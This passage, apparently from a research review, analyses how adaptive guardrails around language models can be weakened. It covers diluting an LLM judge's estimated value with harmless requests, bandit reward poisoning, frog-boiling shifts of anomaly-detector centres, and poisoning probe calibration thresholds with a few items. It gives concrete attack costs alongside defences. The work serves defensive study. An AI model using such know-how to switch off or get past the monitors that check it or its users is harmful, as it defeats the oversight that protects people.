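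The UCB figures depend heavily on the exploration weight. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of UCB that would use a weight of about 15 for rewards that span 10 units. The learner would then check roughly 40 million harmless requests before skipping one, which protects it well but saves the operator nothing. To save anything, the operator has to reduce the weight, which quickly raises the risk. Because the bonus grows so slowly, the wait before the learner retries a neglected option can be exponential in the number of trials already on record. Zeng and colleagues proved a similar result for an attacker who inserts fake rewards, and the learner processes the genuine rewards from harmless requests in the same way.

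When a dilution attack ends, the judge's value rises from −0.01 to 0.02 per call, but by then the learner is hardly running it. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* proves that any rule that explores as little as standard UCB does in a stable environment must sometimes do very badly after such a change. A sliding window helps because old judge calls drop out of the record even while the judge is off, so the uncertainty bonus rises again. With a window of 100,000 requests and a weight of 0.1, the learner would run the judge on about 1% of requests even if it saw only harmless ones. The median wait after the larger attack would then be about 20,000 requests instead of 430,000. A discounted average that updates only when the judge runs has no such effect, because its estimate stays frozen while the judge is off. An operator can also set a minimum checking rate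 directly.

### How separate estimates confine the damage and shared features spread it

A contextual learner keeps separate estimates for different kinds of request, so how it divides requests determines how far one attacker's influence reaches. For example, if an agent reads files and sends email, keeping separate estimates for each tool would stop harmless file requests from lowering the judge's estimated value for email requests.

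Keeping a separate estimate for each account best protects other users, but it lets an attacker reduce checking on their own account with far fewer requests, and they may well send the later attack from that same account. A new account has no record, so the learner needs a starting estimate. If that estimate carries the weight of 1,000 typical calls, 2,000 harmless requests outweigh it, whereas outweighing a record of a million calls shared by all users would take two million.

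Grouping by topic can work better if the groups follow the risk. Suppose one topic makes up 5% of traffic but contains 80% of attacks. In a sample of 10,000 requests, that topic has 500 requests, including 80 attacks, and the judge makes 24 useful catches. Those catches justify 24,000 calls, so the attacker needs more than 23,500 harmless requests on that topic, slightly more than the 20,000 needed against a single average for all traffic. The judge makes too few useful catches on the other topics to justify calling it, so the learner would skip it there without any attack. If the attacks were instead spread evenly over 100 topics of equal size, each topic's estimate would be based on so few catches that 200 harmless requests would be enough to switch the judge off for that topic.

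Most contextual learners don't keep their estimates fully separate, because each group would then have too little data. They describe a request by a list of features $x$ and predict the judge's reward as a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. In a simple version, a reward $R$ changes the prediction for some other request $x'$ by

$$\eta\,(R - w \cdot x)(x \cdot x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $x \cdot x'$ measures how many features the two requests share. A harmless long document that earns less than predicted lowers the predicted value of checking every long document, including those that ask for a risky action. Requests with no features in common don't affect each other.

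CCLUB, the prompt-choosing bandit by Zhang and colleagues, limits this spread by pooling evidence only between groups that look alike. But each new group starts out linked to all existing groups, and CCLUB removes a link only when the two groups' estimates differ by more than their combined uncertainty. Two groups with different risks can also share evidence through a third that resembles both. The performance proof assumes that queries from each group arrive at random with fixed probabilities, and an attacker who floods one group with queries would violate that assumption.

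CCLUB's results also suggest that the number of groups matters little for ordinary performance. Total reward varied by only about 1% between 20 and 200 groups, so an operator might be able to choose the number that makes manipulation harder.

*IDSMorph* (2026), a network-traffic detector that adjusts its own decision boundaries, compares traffic with a reference for the same service and with pooled references from other services. This can expose a corrupted local reference. A similar comparison might flag a topic if the judge's value has fallen there but held steady on others. *IDSMorph* lists sustained poisoning as an unsolved problem, because an attacker who also dominates the other services' traffic can corrupt both kinds of reference.

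### When the attack fails

A large volume of honest traffic can make the attack too expensive. If a guardrail forgets slowly and learns from a million ordinary requests a day as a single stream, the attacker must send more than two million a day. At the price and account limit assumed earlier, that would cost $2,000 and require 2,000 accounts every day.

The guardrail can also account for where its evidence comes from. *WAPP* notes that Imperva's commercial firewall considers the number of observations, the variety of their sources and their spread over time before it relies on what it has learned. If a learner counted at most ten requests per account per day, the same attack would need more than 200,000 accounts.

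Independent incident reports remove the attacker's main advantage, which is that missed attacks leave no record. Ming and colleagues at the security company Sangfor learned of gaps in their guardrail's harm categories mainly from customers. In one example, a bank noticed that the guardrail had let through requests for help with gambling. Suppose an operator reruns the judge on each reported request and, if it catches the attack, records a 10-unit penalty for skipping the judge. A greedy learner drops the judge when the judge's average is barely below zero, so a single report would normally bring it back. Zeng and colleagues likewise note that if a learner receives a steady stream of genuine, unsolicited feedback, the effort their attack requires may have to grow in proportion to the traffic. Reports can be slow, though, and the operator never learns of some harms.

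*LiSA* learns only from reported mistakes, so it learns nothing from a harmless request that gets a correct answer. It also applies a broad rule only if a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy is high enough. For a rule with no contradictions, the 5th percentile of its estimated accuracy is 22% after one confirmation and 87% after twenty. This protects against rules based on little evidence, but it would protect less against an attacker patient enough to file many false reports, which is a different attack from sending harmless requests.

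Dilution has no effect if the decision to run the judge doesn't depend on average reward. In SCOUT, the detector-routing system by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the operator sets the threshold for calling the judge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% to a second classifier that uses roughly three times as much compute. Together the two stages use about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic. If the operator leaves the first stage's threshold alone, a million harmless requests would not make the next suspicious one less likely to reach the second stage. If the operator kept adjusting the threshold so that exactly 10% of live traffic went on, harmless requests that look suspicious could push it up, and some attacks would no longer reach the second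 classifier.

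## What bandit theory proves about poisoning and resistance

Since 2018, theorists have studied how much an attacker must interfere with a bandit to control what it picks. Most of the attackers they model can do more than send harmless requests, so the results must be adapted before they apply to a guardrail.

Bandit theorists measure a learner's performance by its regret, which is the total reward the best single option would have earned minus the total the learner earned. Over $T$ rounds, rules such as UCB keep regret to the order of $\log T$. The natural logarithm grows very slowly, from about 14 at a million rounds to about 21 at a billion. To keep regret this low, the learner has to stop picking inferior options almost entirely, trying each only about $\log T$ times.

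### Attackers who change the rewards

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which option the learner picked in each round and what it earned, and can lower the reward by any amount before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to pick one inferior option, the target, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The paper proves that the attacker can do this against UCB with changes that total on the order of $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. The same total is enough against ε-greedy, a rule that picks an option at random with a small probability, if that probability shrinks in the usual way over time. The attacker doesn't need to know the true average rewards in advance.

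The attack leaves the target's rewards alone and lowers those of the other options until they look worse than the target. The learner then picks the other options only to explore, so the attacker alters rewards only in those rounds. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a total change proportional to the number of rounds $T$, because the learner picks the target almost every time once the attack succeeds.

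An attacker can mislead a learner about an option it rarely tries by changing only a few results. In the running example, if the learner runs the judge on 1,000 of a million ordinary requests, the judge makes about three catches. An attacker who could rewrite two of those catches as misses would make the judge look no better than skipping. If the judge ran on all million requests, the attacker would have to rewrite about 2,000 catches.

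Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, proved that a similar attack works with total reward changes of order $\log T$ against any learner whose regret is of order $\log T$, even if the attacker doesn't know the learner's rule. They also studied attacks on learners that update in batches, where the attacker alters stored rewards before an update. In 1,000 simulated trials with five options and 1,000 stored rounds, every attack succeeded. The changes were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

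Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total change in rewards used to defeat UCB to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, point out that this reduction requires unbounded rewards. They proved that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker needs a total change of order $\log T$. Their proof relies on UCB eventually trying every option at least $\log(t/2)$ times by round $t$, whatever rewards it receives.

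*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) proves that an attacker who perturbs the rewards can steer even learners designed for hostile conditions, provided their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. Exp3, the classic example, randomises its choices so that its regret stays low even if an adversary sets the rewards in advance. If regret grows as $T^\alpha$, the attacker's total change to the rewards is of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. For Exp3, $\alpha$ is one half, so the total over a million rounds is about 32,000 units, ignoring constants. The attacker needs to know only $\alpha$. A learner with lower regret can be steered with a smaller total change, because it abandons losing options faster and leaves the attacker fewer rewards to change.

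Ma and Zhou also give an example in which a learner has low regret even though it always makes the wrong choice. One option loses 1 unit in every round and the other loses $1 - 1/\sqrt{T}$. A learner that always picks the first option has a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, or 1,000 over a million rounds, which is within Exp3's guarantee.

Low regret is an even weaker assurance for a guardrail, because the attacker's own requests affect the benchmark. Suppose an attacker sends 30,000 harmless requests, and 10,000 ordinary ones follow. Running the judge on all of them would lose 100 units, so the best single option is to skip it throughout. A learner that always skips it has zero regret, but lets through 30 attacks that the judge would have caught. Switching the judge on once the harmless requests stopped would have earned 200 units, but standard regret doesn't compare the learner with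 a policy that switches.

### Attackers who add false records

In practice, few attackers can rewrite every reward. Zeng and colleagues studied an attacker who can't change genuine rewards but can add fake records to the learner's history, much as a fake account can post reviews. Each record names an option and a reward within the valid range. The researchers proved that on the order of $\log T$ fake records can make UCB pick the target in nearly all genuine rounds, even if the attacker can add only small batches at intervals. The proof requires the lowest valid reward to be well below the target's true average.

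In one experiment, UCB recommended one of ten films, with rewards simulated from real ratings, and an attacker added fake records to promote the least popular film. Over a million rounds, UCB picked that film 99.68% of the time. When the attacker added the same number of fake records at random times, UCB picked it 0.02% of the time. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on timing, at least against this learner.

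Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, consider an attacker who acts only before deployment. The learner has a warm start, meaning it begins with a log of past choices and rewards. The attacker reads the genuine log, knows the learning rule and the number of rounds, and adds fake records with valid rewards. With high probability, UCB then picks the attacker's target in every round after deployment, even though the rewards in those rounds are genuine.

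The cost depends on how good the target really is. If its average is well above the lowest valid reward, the attacker needs a number of fake records of order $K \log T$, where $K$ is the number of options. With two options, a million rounds, and a target in the middle of a range from 0 to 1, the formula gives somewhat more than 100 records. If the target's average is close to the lowest reward, genuine rewards keep pulling it down after deployment, and the cost rises to the order of

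$$T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}.$$

In the same setting, that comes to about 59,000 records. *Beyond Reward Suppression* proves that no attack that controls every round can use substantially fewer in this case. The paper's attack uses about two thirds of its fake records to make the target look good, and any attack that uses equally few records must also devote a substantial share of them to this.

### What an attacker with only requests can and cannot do

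Suppose the judge has made three catches in 1,000 ordinary calls, for an average reward of 0.02. The attackers above differ greatly in what they must do to lower that average to zero.

| What the attacker controls | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Genuine rewards | Rewriting 2 catches as misses |
| Fake records, with rewards as low as −10 accepted | 2 fake records |
| Fake records, with only possible judge rewards accepted | 2,000 fake records |
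| Requests only | 2,000 harmless requests that the judge reads |

If the guardrail accepts only the two rewards a judge call can earn, 9.99 and −0.01, a fake record lowers the average no more than a harmless request does. With this validation, the attack takes a thousand times as much effort.

An attacker who can write fake records still has one advantage, because they can add to the judge's record after the learner stops running the judge. A harmless request affects that record only if the judge reads it. In the earlier example of a UCB learner with an exploration weight of 0.1, the judge reads only about 4,500 of 100,000 harmless requests. If the attacker could write 6,000 equally bad records directly, the learner wouldn't try the judge again until about its eight-billionth decision. Harmless traffic can't push the judge's average that far down, so the worst delays in the fake-data theorems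 don't apply to it.

The $\log T$ scaling of attacker effort doesn't carry over as a general rule either. An attacker with only requests can't tell exactly when the judge runs, limit their effort to those rounds, or erase a catch. While the learner still samples ordinary traffic, the attacker must keep outnumbering ordinary users two to one, so their effort grows in proportion to the traffic. But if the learner rarely or never retries a check it has dropped, a single burst can be enough.

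Some of the theory does apply. A record based on few observations is easy to distort. Warm starts are also exposed, because harmless requests sent while the operator collects the log become part of it. But those requests can't make skipping look better than it is, because skipping always earns 0. When the target's reward is close to the lowest, the attack in *Beyond Reward Suppression* that takes the least effort relies on making the target look better, which isn't possible here.

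Timing also favours the guardrail. The attackers in the papers by Jun and colleagues and by Liu and Shroff act after seeing the learner's choice, whereas someone sending a harmless request must send it before the guardrail decides whether to run the judge. Liu and Shroff say this difference explains why their result is so pessimistic while other theorists have found learners that resist corruption.

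### Learners that tolerate some corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the main model of such learners. Their attacker knows the learner's past choices and its current probabilities, but must alter the rewards before the learner picks. If $r_t(a)$ is the genuine reward of option $a$ in round $t$ and $\tilde r_t(a)$ is the altered one, the total corruption is

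$$C = \sum_t \max_a |\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)|.$$

One of their examples is close to a dilution attack. A bot makes searches that trigger a competitor's advertisement but never clicks on it, so the advertisement appears to have a low click rate. The system records each missing click accurately, but these records aren't evidence of how real customers respond to the advertisement.

Ordinary learners perform badly when rewards are corrupted because they base most of their decisions on a short early phase. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of a learner in parallel. The slower copies receive only a small random share of the rounds, which limits their exposure to corruption, and they can overrule the faster ones. The method works without being given the total corruption $C$. Its regret grows in proportion to $C$, and they proved that such growth is unavoidable for any learner whose regret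 stays at the order of $\log T$ when no one attacks it.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improved the bound with an algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs of increasing length and estimates each option's shortfall using only the previous epoch. It tries options that look worse less often, but never drops one permanently. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most of order

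$$KC + L\sum_{i \neq i^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_i},$$

where $i^*$ is the best option, $\Delta_i$ is the gap between its average reward and that of option $i$, and $L$ is a factor that grows only slightly faster than $\log T$. In the earlier bound, $C$ was also divided by the gaps, which made small gaps very costly. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists later extensions to other settings, including linear rewards and several cooperating learners.

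We can apply this bound to the guardrail by treating each harmless request as an ordinary one whose judge reward the attacker has replaced with −0.01. The replacement changes the reward only when the ordinary request would have produced a catch, which happens 0.3% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average corruption is therefore 0.003 per harmless request, or only 60 over 20,000 such requests.

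By comparison, the judge's advantage over skipping is only 0.002 per ordinary request on the same scale. If the 20,000 harmless requests are mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, a learner that skips the judge every time has a regret of 60 in the model. BARBAR's bound allows at least 120 even without its hidden constants, so it guarantees nothing at this level of dilution. The bound is more useful when the attacker supplies a small part of the traffic.

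The published constants are also a poor match for a check that rarely catches anything. With $\delta$ set to 0.05, BARBAR would run the judge on about half of roughly the first six billion requests, because it would treat the two options as nearly equal until then. Even without poisoning, about 25 of every 100 attacks would get through during that time, compared with 10 if the judge always ran. BARBAR would be hard to mislead in this example mainly because it learns so slowly. An operator could still adopt its rule of never dropping a check permanently. Random subsampling is less helpful against sustained dilution, because a random sample contains the same proportion of harmless requests as the full stream.

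### Rewards the attacker cannot falsify

Rangi and colleagues give the learner a way to pay for a verified reward, which the attacker can't alter. They proved that about $\log T$ verifications are both necessary and sufficient to restore regret of order $\log T$, however much the attacker changes the other rewards. The simplest method verifies every reward during an initial exploration phase, commits to the option that looks best, and ignores all later rewards. The expected number of verifications is of order

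$$\sum_{i \neq i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2},$$

so options that are nearly equal in value require many more.

A fixed budget of $B$ verifications therefore offers less protection. Rangi and colleagues proved that if the attacker can change as many rewards as they like, the worst-case regret is at least of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$. Quadrupling the budget only halves that bound. For an attacker who must act before the learner picks, they showed that combining verification with BARBAR makes regret grow roughly with the smaller of $C$ and $T/\sqrt{B}$.

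For a guardrail, verification would mean that a trusted process labels a small sample of requests. Human reviewers could do this, or a stronger model could do it later, when speed matters less. Verification directly defends against false rewards, such as those from dishonest user reports. It doesn't automatically stop dilution, because the rewards from harmless requests are already correct, and a learner that verified every one of them could still settle on skipping the judge.

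The trusted process therefore has to control which requests enter the sample as well as how they are labelled. It could draw a few requests from each established account so that one busy account can't dominate. In the running example, 5,000 ordinary requests should contain 15 attacks that only the judge would catch, and the judge is worth running if there are more than five. The chance of finding five or fewer, and wrongly concluding that the judge isn't worth running, is about 0.3%. With a sample of 1,000, the chance of making that mistake is about 20%. The general formula would give millions of verifications over a million rounds, because it covers much noisier rewards.

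If the operator instead draws 5,000 requests at random while the attacker sends three harmless requests for every ordinary one, the expected number of catches falls below four. Even perfect labels would then support the wrong decision for traffic after the attack.

### A test for inconsistent rewards

A learner can also look for signs of tampering in its own records. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a test that computes a confidence interval around an option's average after every new reward. After $n$ rewards, the interval extends on each side by

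$$\beta(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{\pi^2 N n^2}{3\delta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of options, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a false alarm over the whole run. If the option's true average has stayed the same, it should lie inside all the intervals. The test raises an alarm when no single value does.

The test works well against attackers who leave early rewards unchanged and then lower later ones. In simulations with 10 and 30 options, it detected Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB with high probability. Wang and colleagues don't specify how the learner should respond to an alarm, although they mention restarting the reward estimates as one possibility.

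An attacker can evade the test by lowering an option's rewards by the same amount from the first one onward, because the altered rewards are then consistent with each other. Against UCB and ε-greedy, a hidden attack's success depends partly on luck. If the first reward the learner receives exceeds the target's true average by more than $\beta(1)$, an attack that changes the rewards by only a small total amount is very unlikely to succeed undetected. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues' attack stays hidden and succeeds with high probability, with a total change to the rewards of order $\log T$. They also constructed learning rules against which a hidden attack almost always works.

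Dilution changes the average reward over time, so in principle this kind of test could detect it. In practice, the published version can't, because catches are too rare and their rewards too large. Rewards in the running example span 10 units, so $\sigma$ is 5. After 1,000 judge calls, the interval extends almost one unit on each side of the average, while harmless traffic can move the average by at most 0.03. The intervals would need millions of calls to become narrow enough, but a few thousand harmless requests can make the learner drop the judge.

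Counting catches directly would be more sensitive. If the judge usually makes three catches per 1,000 calls, the chance of none in the next 2,000 is about 0.25%, so an uninterrupted run of harmless requests would be noticeable. If the attacker mixed the same 2,000 requests with 1,000 ordinary ones, the judge would typically make three catches in those 3,000 calls instead of the usual nine. A count that low has about a 2% chance of occurring without an attack, so a guardrail that raised an alarm at every such count would soon produce many false alarms.

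## How gradual traffic shifts a learned baseline or threshold

Some guardrails learn what ordinary traffic looks like and flag requests that differ greatly from it, or set a threshold that flags a fixed share of recent requests. They don't estimate how useful a check is. Typical harmless requests do little to loosen such a detector, because they resemble the traffic it has already learned from. The attacker needs harmless requests that are slightly unusual but close enough to normal for the detector to accept and learn from. Each one shifts the learned baseline a little, so the attacker can make the next one more unusual.

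### Frog-boiling and its early targets

This method is named after the story of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats slowly. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) applied it to network coordinate systems, which give every computer in a network an artificial position so that the distance between two positions predicts the delay between the two computers. A popular BitTorrent program used one of these systems. Earlier researchers had disrupted them with simple attacks and proposed filtering out extreme inputs as a defence. Frog-boiling keeps each false input small enough to pass the filter. In Chan-Tin and colleagues' experiments, it was more disruptive than the attacks the filters were meant to stop, and they concluded that outlier detection alone can't secure these systems.

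Rubinstein and colleagues compared quick and slow poisoning in *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009). The detector they attacked uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across a backbone network, and it flags traffic that those patterns don't explain. An attacker can add meaningless traffic, called chaff, so that the patterns come to include the kind of variation a later attack will cause. Doing this quickly takes a lot of chaff. The slow "Boiling Frog" version needed significantly less and took only moderately longer. Even small attacks undermined the detector.

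The same group's defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces standard PCA with a version from robust statistics, which limits the influence of extreme measurements. The group reported that poisoning seriously distorted standard PCA but had little effect on the robust version. Such methods generally assume that most of the data is clean, so ANTIDOTE may protect less well in a small service where one attacker could supply most of the traffic.

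### How far one accepted request can move the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the limits of gradual poisoning for a very simple detector. It represents each request as a point and keeps a centre $c$, the average of $n$ initial points. A new point $x$ counts as normal if it lies within a fixed radius $r$ of the centre, and the detector learns only from points it accepts. If it remembers everything, the $i$-th accepted point moves the centre to

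$$c' = c + \frac{x-c}{n+i}.$$

If it keeps a window of fixed size $n$, the new centre is

$$c' = c + \frac{x-c}{n}.$$

In this second version, each new point effectively replaces a point at the current mean. Removing a random old point has the same expected result, and removing the oldest, as a sliding window does, has a similar result.

An accepted point is never more than $r$ from the centre, so with a fixed window it can move the centre by at most $r/n$. The attacker achieves this maximum by placing every point at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack they eventually want to send. Let $D_i$ be the distance the centre has moved after $i$ such points, measured in radii. With a fixed window,

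$$D_i = \frac{i}{n},$$

while with a growing memory

$$D_i \leq \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

Under the second result, which goes back to work by Nelson and Joseph in 2006, the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance. The table applies both formulas to a detector with $n = 1{,}000$, assuming the attacker supplies all the traffic.

| Distance to move the centre | Points needed, fixed window | Points needed, growing memory |
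|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 500 | at least 649 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | at least 1,719 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | at least 6,390 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | at least 147,414 |

The two memories offer similar protection when the attacker needs to shift the baseline only a short distance. The growing memory is much safer over long distances, but only because it becomes steadily less able to learn anything, including genuine changes in what users send. As with reward estimates, forgetting lets the detector adapt but also shortens the attack.

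In simulations by Kloft and Laskov, poisoned points still shifted the centre when each new point replaced its nearest neighbour in the window. This rule should keep the window varied and make clustered poisoned points mostly replace one another. With a window of 100 points and 500 poisoned ones, the centre moved at a steady rate that increased with the number of dimensions. In high dimensions the rule was less secure than replacing an average point. This is discouraging for guardrails, since language models usually represent text in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

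An attacker has more trouble placing real requests than abstract points, because not every point corresponds to a valid input. In an earlier version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) ran the attack on recorded web traffic, with a window of 250 requests and one example from each of 20 classes of real exploit. The attack again progressed linearly, but at about half the rate given by the fixed-window formula. They attributed the difference to the approximations needed to build real requests. Their method also tended to produce very long requests, which an operator might notice.

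AdaptiveGuard, the system by Yang and colleagues, also measures distance from the centres of known groups of prompts. If an operator regularly recomputed the centre of the safe group from live traffic, an attacker could send harmless requests to try to move it towards a future attack. The novelty detector might then treat that attack as familiar and never flag it for training. But the harmless requests would have to lie in the right direction, so the attacker would need to know more than someone diluting an average reward.

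### Why the share of traffic matters more than patience

The table assumes that no ordinary requests arrive during the attack. Now suppose that each point comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and from an ordinary user otherwise. With a fixed window, an attacker's point moves the centre outward by $1/n$ radii. An ordinary point moves it back by $D/n$ on average, because ordinary points are still spread around the original centre. The two effects balance when

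$$\nu = (1-\nu)D, \qquad\text{or}\qquad D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, one with 20% by 0.25, and one with half by a full radius. An attack that starts 1.5 radii from the centre is accepted only if the centre moves half a radius, which takes more than a third of the traffic. (One sentence in the paper reverses the inequality in the condition for failure, but the theorem gives it in this direction.) The limit applies to the average, so chance can move the centre further when the window is small. In simulations with a 5% share and a window of 100,000, the centre stayed close to the prediction over 500,000 steps.

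This is much better protection than a long memory gives, but it depends on ordinary requests continuing to pull the centre back. As the centre moves, some of them fall outside the accepted region. The detector then rejects them and stops learning from them, which speeds up the attack. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to limit the false-alarm rate. If the detector rejects more than a share $\alpha$ of ordinary requests, it returns to a stored safe state. The expected displacement is then at most

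$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\nu$ at 5% and $\alpha$ at 1%, this comes to 0.063 radii, compared with 0.053 in the simpler model. The proof assumes that ordinary requests are spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack. It also assumes that the operator can measure false alarms among ordinary requests, which requires separating those requests from the attacker's. This is hard in practice because the attacker's requests are harmless too.

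Controlling a small share of the traffic can still help an attacker whose intended request is just outside the accepted region. An attack that starts at 1.04 radii needs a displacement of only 0.04 radii, which an attacker can achieve with 5% of the traffic. The bound therefore protects best when the guardrail represents attacks as very different from ordinary requests.

### An industrial detector that resisted poisoning

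More complicated detectors don't always fail in the same way. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), Kravchik and Shabtai tried to poison autoencoders that detect attacks on industrial control systems. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal sensor readings, it reconstructs similar readings well, so a large error suggests something is wrong. These detectors retrain on new data from the plant, which gives an attacker a chance to poison them.

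Kravchik and Shabtai developed two algorithms that generate poisoned readings to hide an attack from the detector. The algorithms worked only for a small set of attack types and magnitudes. On SWaT, a popular dataset from a water-treatment testbed, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that neural-network detectors for physical systems may be harder to poison than those for malware or images.

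*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, an extended study by Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), assumes a strong attacker who knows the detector's design and settings, controls one or more sensors, and can make them report any values. The attacker either knows when to insert readings for the next round of training or has to insert them repeatedly. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so each change has to be gradual. For the poisoning to succeed, the retrained detector must miss the planned attack and raise no alarms on normal readings, because false alarms would alert the operator.

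In a working plant, the controller reacts to a false reading as if it were true, which changes the physical process and may make the poison easier to detect. Most earlier studies used fixed recordings, which can't capture this reaction, so Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process.

They report that both algorithms were effective in an evaluation on synthetic data, testbed data and, for one algorithm, the simulated plant. This qualifies the earlier result but doesn't reverse it. Poisoning had already hidden some attacks in the 2020 paper, and ten attacks on one testbed were never enough to show that autoencoders in general resist poisoning. It is unclear how much of the observed resistance would carry over to a guardrail. Sensor readings in a plant have to be consistent with one another and with the laws of physics, whereas someone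 writing a prompt has far more freedom. However, a user can't falsify other people's requests the way a compromised sensor can replace every genuine reading.

Switching off retraining may not be an option for these systems. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, in which the data had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older set was useless.

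### How eleven requests can lift a threshold

A guardrail can be easier to poison if it adjusts only its threshold. Suppose an operator takes $n$ recent benign items and sets the threshold so that it flags at most a share $A$ of them. Choose a score $s$ that none of these items reaches, and add $m$ items that score above it. The added items now make up $m/(n+m)$ of the sample. If that share is greater than $A$, a threshold at $s$ would flag too many items, so the new threshold has to be higher. This happens when

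$$\frac{m}{n+m} > A, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m > \frac{nA}{1-A}.$$

With 1,000 benign items and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the right-hand side is $10/0.99$, or about 10.1. Ten added items make up 0.99% of the enlarged sample and eleven make up 1.09%, so eleven are enough. Once there are enough high-scoring items, the threshold can jump above $s$ in a single update, whereas each point the centroid detector accepts can move its centre only a short distance.

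In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim give a more general formula,

$$m > \frac{n(A-F)}{1-A},$$

where $F$ is the share of ordinary items that already score at least $s$. With $F = 0$ it gives the same 10.1. If 0.5% of ordinary items already score that high, six added items are enough.

Shire and Kim set the threshold of each probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations, to flag 1% of benign prompts. After a model update, the worst false-alarm rate was 15%. Their simplest repair is to score 1,000 stored benign prompts with the new model and reset the threshold. When the stored prompts were clean, the repaired probes flagged between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts across nine combinations of model update and dataset.

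They then poisoned the 1,000-item reference with the harmful prompts that scored highest. With ten poisoned items, the guardrail flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts in all nine cases. In four cases, five items were enough to reduce detection by at least ten percentage points. The calculation called for eleven items, but ten were enough here because the probe's threshold is one of the scores in the sample. With ten poisoned items at the top, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, which is higher than every ordinary item's score.

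The same kind of poisoning had little effect on realignment, which maps the new model's activations to resemble the old model's. The poisoning changed the false-alarm rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases. Realignment uses information from the whole reference, while the threshold depends only on the top 1%. Realignment isn't a full substitute, because it often left the false-alarm rate well away from its target even without an attack.

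### Whether harmless requests are enough

In Shire and Kim's experiment, the attacker could write to the stored reference, which an ordinary user cannot do, and labelled harmful prompts as benign. Shire and Kim also changed the threshold once, after a model update, whereas an adaptive guardrail might change its threshold every day.

Harmless requests can also raise the threshold if they score high enough, but they are less effective than harmful ones. Shire and Kim found that an attacker using high-scoring benign prompts needed at least as large a share of the reference as one using harmful prompts. A harmless request also cannot raise the threshold above its own score, so the guardrail will still flag an attack that scores higher than any harmless request the attacker can write. The danger is greatest from attacks whose scores overlap with those of borderline but legitimate requests, such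 as the requests Pfister and colleagues wrote.

An attacker can still shift the threshold when every label is correct. Suppose the guardrail flags a borderline request, and a human reviewer rightly decides that it is harmless. If the operator adds that request to the benign reference, it counts towards the attacker's eleven. If the operator instead leaves out every flagged request, the reference contains only items below the current threshold. Flagging the top 1% of those items then lowers the threshold at every update, so the guardrail blocks more and more legitimate users.

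The formula also shows that a stricter limit on false alarms makes the attack easier. With 1,000 benign items, an attacker needs 53 high-scoring items at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only two at a rate of 0.1%. At a fixed rate, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the benign sample, so the attacker's share of the total hardly changes. With 100,000 benign items and a rate of 1%, the attacker needs 1,011 items, about 1% of the total. By comparison, moving the centroid by one radius takes half the traffic, and diluting the judge's reward in the running example takes two thirds.

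An operator might instead set the threshold from all live traffic, without deciding which requests are benign. Shire and Kim tested such a method on samples of 1,000 prompts, of which 1% were harmful. The method keeps the threshold at the same rank before and after an update, so it flags the same share of traffic. Poisoning 1% of the sample reduced detection to between 15% and 49%, and poisoning 2% reduced it to below 2%. Even without deliberate poisoning, detection fell to between 20% and 32% when the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% after the update, because the extra attacks took up most of the places above the threshold.

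Harmless traffic has the opposite effect on this kind of threshold. If an attacker floods the service with low-scoring requests, fewer of the top 1% are attacks, and the threshold falls. The guardrail then catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate requests, whereas the same flood would lead a reward-based learner to drop the judge.

### What clean calibration data changes

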